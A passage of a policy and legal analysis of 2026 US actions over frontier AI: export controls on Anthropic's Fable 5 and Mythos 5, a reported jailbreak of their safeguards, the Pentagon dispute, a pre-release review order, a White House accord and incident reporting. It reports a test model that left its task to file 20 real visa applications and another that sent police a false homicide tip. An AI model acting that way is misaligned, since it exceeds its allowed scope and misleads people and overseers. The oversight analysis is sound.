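While the Trump administration was challenging state AI laws as too burdensome, it began deciding who could use one developer's most capable models. Congress had passed no AI law giving it that power. Officials relied on requests in the spring, then turned in June to export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

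### Requests about Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Through the programme, Anthropic gave the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies access to its new Mythos model, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. The company considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

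Federal agencies also wanted to use Mythos. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked with senior White House officials about possible collaboration, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model around the same time. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

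Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to any more customers. Officials feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. *Government control of AI has begun*, from the newsletter Transformer, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Officials had no specific power to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, at the risk of worsening its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

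The FDA had put similar pressure on Sarepta in 2025, when it asked the company to stop shipping a gene therapy. But the FDA could have used its formal powers over drugs if Sarepta kept refusing, while in April it was not obvious what the White House could do if Anthropic refused.

### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its latest model. Fable 5 went to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two versions share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests and block them.

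Anthropic had let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, although the executive order of 2 June made such reviews voluntary.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and it switched off both models for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available. The Associated Press'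 *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In 2023 OpenAI could comply with Italy's order by blocking users in that country, because an IP address roughly indicates a user's location. It does not show whether a user in Ohio is an American or a Canadian on a work visa. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship information. If Anthropic can verify that information, American users might keep their access under a similar order.

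Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed over 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong users and found the safeguards appropriate for this group. Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions again, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

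The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the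 troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Lutnick also described a much broader aim than keeping a hacking tool away from foreign spies. He wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

### How the export order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter:

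- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

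BIS can impose such a requirement on one company through an *"is informed" letter*. The process is short:

1. BIS decides that a product poses a risk, even if the company did not previously need a licence to export it.
2. It informs the company in a private letter, and the requirement takes effect at once. BIS does not have to publish a proposal or take comments.
3. The company must then either get a licence for the transfers that the letter covers or stop making them.

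BIS has often used these letters to restrict chip exports, including some of NVIDIA's sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede public rules. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, including citizens of American allies.

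The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on *deemed exports*. If an American company gives controlled technology to a French engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule.

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could end up with military-intelligence users in countries of concern. He did not explain how such users would get or use the models. Semafor had reported an earlier US concern that some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, one of them reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis, but it found no precedent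 for using this provision against every foreigner regardless of country.

The department also skipped a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler's answer is more consistent with the military-intelligence provision than with the power over emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had already pointed out that the 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying such technologies. They asked Lutnick whether the department had taken these steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them.

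### Whether using a model is an export

When a foreigner sends Fable 5 a request, a computer that Anthropic controls sends back a response. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export. That depends on whether the controlled technology is the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The government's case is strongest for the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that they are the technology itself, much like a secret design. The Biden administration had written a rule to control exports of the most advanced weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights alone would have left the public service running, because Anthropic does not send Fable 5's weights to customers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, possibly including people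 Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

Outputs are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and sending them to a foreigner would then be an export. Most answers, such as a recipe or a meeting summary, clearly would not qualify. The letter restricted both models in full and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone make. A blanket ban based on outputs would therefore have to be a precaution, and Rozenshtein says that would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

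The order depended on the third theory, that access itself is an export, which is the weakest of the three. BIS had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS's 2016 rule excludes merely potential access to technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

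The government's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its ability even though the weights never move. This can happen through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing with its models. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rules but less so as policy, because distillation can be much quicker and more useful to a competitor than reconstructing source code.

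No court decided whether the government had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A company that is losing sales every day has good reason to negotiate even if it thinks it would win in court, so the government may be able to use a doubtful power repeatedly without a court ruling on it.

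### How serious the flaw was

The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and that officials received a report of it, but they disagree about almost everything that followed. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's account. He said the flaw made a cyberweapon operable. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused because it put keeping a consumer product on sale above safety. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after "begging them for hours".

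Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In the examples it had seen, Fable 5 had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. No tester had found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

After the shutdown, Anthropic ran the examples from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards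 extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the flaw that Amazon reported. The company named the models it compared, while the government published no technical findings. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks rather than "a phone call", and named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. If CAISI thought as highly of the safeguards as Anthropic reports, it is hard to see which evaluation supported a worldwide ban.

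Still, Anthropic's tests show only how dangerous those particular results were. Officials did not know on 12 June whether the same gap would let a skilled attacker reach more of the model's abilities, and Anthropic says the unrestricted version is better at hacking than all but the best human experts. That could justify stopping the service briefly while the two sides investigated, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

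The accounts of the hours before the letter may be compatible. A person close to Anthropic said the administration first contacted the company about the problem that Friday. During a few hours of urgent calls, officials who thought they had found a weapon could have taken Anthropic's response as stubborn refusal, while the company, which thought the flaw was trivial, could have felt it was being given a demand without an explanation.

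### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of political motive

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The two had been in dispute since the winter over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons that kill without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

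On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it didn't, he would either declare it a *supply chain risk* or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

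The designation rested on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The law at issue there, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the Pentagon's four-page memo justifying the designation, an official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during military operations. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access the models once the military was using them. On 4 March, a day after the designation, the same official had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

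The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the designation under the other law, section 4713 of Title 41. It refused in April to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed other rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

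This history makes it reasonable to suspect a political motive for the export order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and said it proved that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. According to Judge Lin's findings, officials had already tried once to make an example of the company.

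But the Commerce Department issued the June order, and it had a specific report to act on. Parts of the government were using Mythos and wanted more of it. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and a campaign to ruin the company would probably have lasted longer. Most plausibly, Amazon's report triggered the order, and the earlier dispute made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. The order also had no interagency review. Such a review would have included the Pentagon, but experts in other departments might have questioned a worldwide ban.

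### Criticism of the order as arbitrary

Even people who wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models objected to how it acted in this case. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, but Anthropic complained that the process was not transparent, fair or based on technical facts. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

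Older safety regimes give the recipient more explanation or recourse. The FDA must give written reasons for a clinical hold, and a British firm can appeal against a prohibition notice to a tribunal. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic had to learn through negotiation what would satisfy the department. Other developers could learn little from the outcome because the government did not publish the criteria it had applied.

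Anthropic also argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. This would be decisive against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall. It does not show that no jailbreak should, so regulators need some way to tell a minor one from a dangerous one. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

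- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the scale's first criterion. But the companies writing the scale are the ones that would have to withdraw their models, so a government would need to check it independently before relying on it.

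The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposed requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model. They would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The written finding would have helped Anthropic most, because it would have given the company specific claims to challenge. The time limit would have changed little, because the department lifted the order after 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm may be too strict. The FDA can stop a drug trial before anyone falls ill, and a government that found a truly universal jailbreak in a model with Mythos's abilities would not want to wait for the first attack.

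The administration defended its method mainly by pointing to its speed. A Commerce Department spokesman said the government had addressed its security concerns in just two weeks. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Speed is an advantage when a product reaches hundreds of millions of people within days, but foreign governments and companies had no say in how US officials acted. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies expressed frustration at their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

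### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration had asked the company to stagger the release while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. It described the limited launch as temporary and expected to release GPT-5.6 more widely in the following weeks.

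The Pentagon had accepted OpenAI as a supplier on the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic rejected, and the two were not in a feud. The government's request to OpenAI therefore weakens the theory that it cared only about punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

OpenAI could legally have refused, as Anthropic could have in April. But by late June, every American developer had seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best products offline in one evening. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they skipped the voluntary reviews.

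## June–December 2026: US pre-release review, the White House accord and incident reporting

The voluntary reviews Kessler had in mind come from an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export letter to Anthropic. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only if Congress has given the president that power. This one invites AI developers to cooperate. By December the administration had added an unpublished testing framework, an accord with six companies and a demand for incident reports, all without a new law.

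### The order of 2 June

The order's section on frontier models deals with one danger, their ability to hack computers. The text, available in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. The agencies maintain a *classified benchmark*, a secret set of tests of a model's hacking abilities. They also decide what result makes it a *covered frontier model*.
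2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

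The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But because they are secret, a developer must ask the government whether its model is covered. The benchmark is also narrower than the state laws on frontier models. It would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but hacked poorly.

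The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeated the point and contrasted the order with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The disclaimer stops agencies from claiming a licensing power under this order, but another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on such powers when it sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June.

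The order also does not explain what officials may do if a model alarms them. The FDA also has 30 days to consider a new drug trial, and can impose a clinical hold in that time. At the end of the AI review, officials can only ask the developer to wait, or look for another law that lets them intervene.

### The unpublished framework

Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The meeting resulted in a voluntary framework for the reviews, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework, and smaller AI companies were unhappy.

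Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. In September, a group of organisations asked for the framework's full text in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that Congress needed the text to draft its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

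There is much less reason to keep the procedure secret than the benchmark. An attacker would gain little from knowing which official can ask for a delay, how long the delay can last or how a company can object. Those details matter a great deal to a small developer that was not at the August meeting and may have to plan a launch around them.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Dean Ball, the former adviser to the administration, had already described the requests about Mythos in April as an improvised licensing regime. In October, the legal publication Lawfare used similar language in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that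 no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, the export order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later developer.

OpenAI provided the best evidence for this when it waited 12 days for the administration's permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, though no law required it to. When the company limited the launch on 26 June, Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

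The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a competitor releases its own. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism while the framework stays secret. The think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

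The administration maintains that its approach is a partnership. In its June fact sheet, the White House denied "picking winners and losers". On 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In these statements, neither the White House nor Vance explained why OpenAI needed approval.

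The administration is right about the law. A developer that releases its model without the NSA's review breaks no rule in the June order, whereas selling an unapproved drug is illegal in the United States. But a developer that did this in July would have risked a letter like the one Anthropic received, so "licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened to OpenAI that summer. Most of the evidence is private, which makes it harder to know how well the description fits later models or other companies.

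The companies are worse off in one way than they would be under a real licensing system. OpenAI faced a delay without the published criteria, deadlines and process for requesting reconsideration that drug companies have.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which concerned how companies control their own models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so in official documents the term now covers ordinary AI systems as well as hypothetical ones that far exceed human abilities.

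Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023. The text, a single page plus signatures, calls for four layers of controls and audits:

- Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking other people's systems.
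- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is more specific than the 2023 commitments, particularly about who checks whom. The third and fourth layers matter most because a company's managers can overrule its safety staff. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

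But the accord's four layers don't include a level of risk at which a company must stop. In the Seoul pledges of 2024, companies had at least promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable and to hold back any model that exceeded it. An auditor under the accord could find that a company's controls worked as designed even if the model was too dangerous to release.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

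As with the 2023 commitments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would struggle to prove deception, because the agency and a company could argue for years about what counts as good controls.

### Twenty visa applications

By 4 October Trump had announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee this work. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that its members would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

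Its first case arrived within a week. Anthropic had asked a model it was testing to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached.

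Anthropic discovered the problem in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October and the task force the next day. The company also disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July.

The task force replied on 9 October with a public statement to the whole industry, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Under the statement, AI companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, repair the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and take steps to prevent a repeat. The task force's leaders called this process "not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate late reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

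Faster reporting would have helped only a little here, because more than four months passed between the first visa application and its discovery, and only about two weeks between the discovery and the report. Reducing the longer delay would take better monitoring of agents during tests. The accord's first layer includes a similar request, but the October statement mostly covers what a company does after it finds an incident.

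### Whether the demand has legal force

On the public evidence, the task force's statement is a request, though it is worded like an order. It does not cite a law that requires companies to report, and Curi and colleagues also found no clear account of how officials would enforce it or what penalties they could impose. By contrast, the Biden administration cited the Defense Production Act when it made developers report safety tests in 2023. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently meaning the accord. But under the accord, auditors and safety teams report to a company's own board, and the task force addressed its statement to all AI companies, including those that never signed.

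Some existing laws could still apply to a company that handles an incident badly. Lying to federal officials can be a crime, and Cruise paid $500,000 for filing a false report about its driverless taxi. But these laws do little about a company that stays silent when no law requires it to report.

Prosecutors could also use anti-hacking laws. Under the June order, the attorney general was to prioritize cases in which people use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But these laws generally require intent, and Anthropic had not intended to contact the State Department. A prosecutor would have an easier case against a company that knew its agent was breaking into other people's systems and let it continue.

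A refusal could have other consequences. The government buys AI services, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model offline in an evening. Companies may well report incidents for these reasons, but they have to guess which ones the task force wants to hear about.

### A definition of an AI control incident

The task force began to address this at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It asked Michael to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

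The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. It introduces the idea of a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises the controls its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

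The guidance excludes incidents that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. A jailbreak and a control incident can cause the same damage but need different repairs. A developer has to make its model harder to manipulate after a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic had to explain after the visa applications why a model left a test when nobody was trying to manipulate it.

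A control incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, so the definition is much broader than those in California, New York and Illinois law, which mostly require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look much like a control incident. Under the state definitions, they would probably not have triggered a report unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

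The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Aviation regulators collect such reports because a problem that repeatedly causes near-misses is likely to cause an accident eventually. An AI company that follows the guidance would also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before letting the system run again.

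This is good advice, but it may hurt a company that follows it. Hoefer points out that a candid report can reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of this. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short, vague report, from which the government and other developers would learn very little.

In American aviation, if a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential programme run by NASA, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Similar protection, limited to how the report can be used, might make AI companies more candid too. If it also shielded them from paying for the damage, they would have less reason to prevent incidents.

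### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable that it had agreed with the six companies, with Elon Musk's company now appearing as SpaceX rather than xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the terms:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
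| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges are still voluntary, but specific dates make them easier to check. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The dates also make the FTC's power over deceptive promises slightly more relevant. The FTC's chair, who is one of the task force's leaders, has not publicly threatened to use that power to enforce the pledges.

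Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could work if an auditor helps to identify gaps early, but an auditor who helps to write the standards is less independent when judging whether the company meets them. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, whereas Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028.

### The Justice Department's guidance

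On the same day, the Justice Department issued guidance on how federal prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's rules, checks and training meant to keep its staff within the law. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the guidance concerns compliance with existing law and does not create a general standard for AI.

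Stephen Weiss, a senior official at the department, named three good practices: limiting an AI agent's authority, monitoring its effects in real time and welcoming independent tests. Ignoring this advice is not a crime, but American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to accept. If an agent's conduct led to a criminal investigation, a company that had given it unlimited access and had not monitored it would be in a worse position than one that had taken precautions. A warning from a British safety inspector works similarly.

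The guidance, unlike the accord, also covers companies that only use AI. A bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money has the same reason to heed it as the agent's developer.

### Legal duties and political pressure

This section includes the export letter and the state laws for comparison because they bind developers in a way that the administration's other measures do not.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What a company risks by ignoring it |
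|---|---|---|
| Export letter of 12 June | Yes, until the department lifted it | Criminal and civil penalties |
| State reporting laws | Yes, for the developers they cover | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| June order and August framework | No; the order binds federal agencies | A request to delay, or another export letter |
| White House accord and its deadlines | No | Official displeasure and, possibly, a claim of deception |
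| October demand for incident reports | No law cited | Official displeasure; prosecution if it lies to officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No | Little by itself |
| Justice Department guidance | No, but the criminal laws behind it do | Harsher treatment if prosecutors investigate |

The pressure has had some effect. Within months, while Congress was still debating what a law should contain, OpenAI delayed a launch and six competitors agreed to let outsiders inspect their safety controls. A voluntary system can also change quickly if the first version works badly, which is useful while officials are still learning what can go wrong.

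Pressure works best on companies that want something from Washington. An American developer with government contracts and a planned share sale has much more to lose from a quarrel with the White House than a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. Companies that comply also have no formal decision to challenge. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because its supply chain designation was a formal decision, but OpenAI would have found it harder to sue over a request it had accepted.

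The arrangements may not last. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements on his first day back in office, and a later president could abandon the June order and the task force just as easily.

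## August–December 2026: the European Union's first use of its powers over AI models

The European Union has a law specifically for general AI models, which the US administration lacked. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question the developers of the most capable models, test those models, fine the companies and take a model off the European market. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this enforcement. National regulators do not enforce this part of the Act, so OpenAI could not argue that another country's authority had taken over the case, as it did to get its Italian privacy fine overturned.

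### What developers have to do

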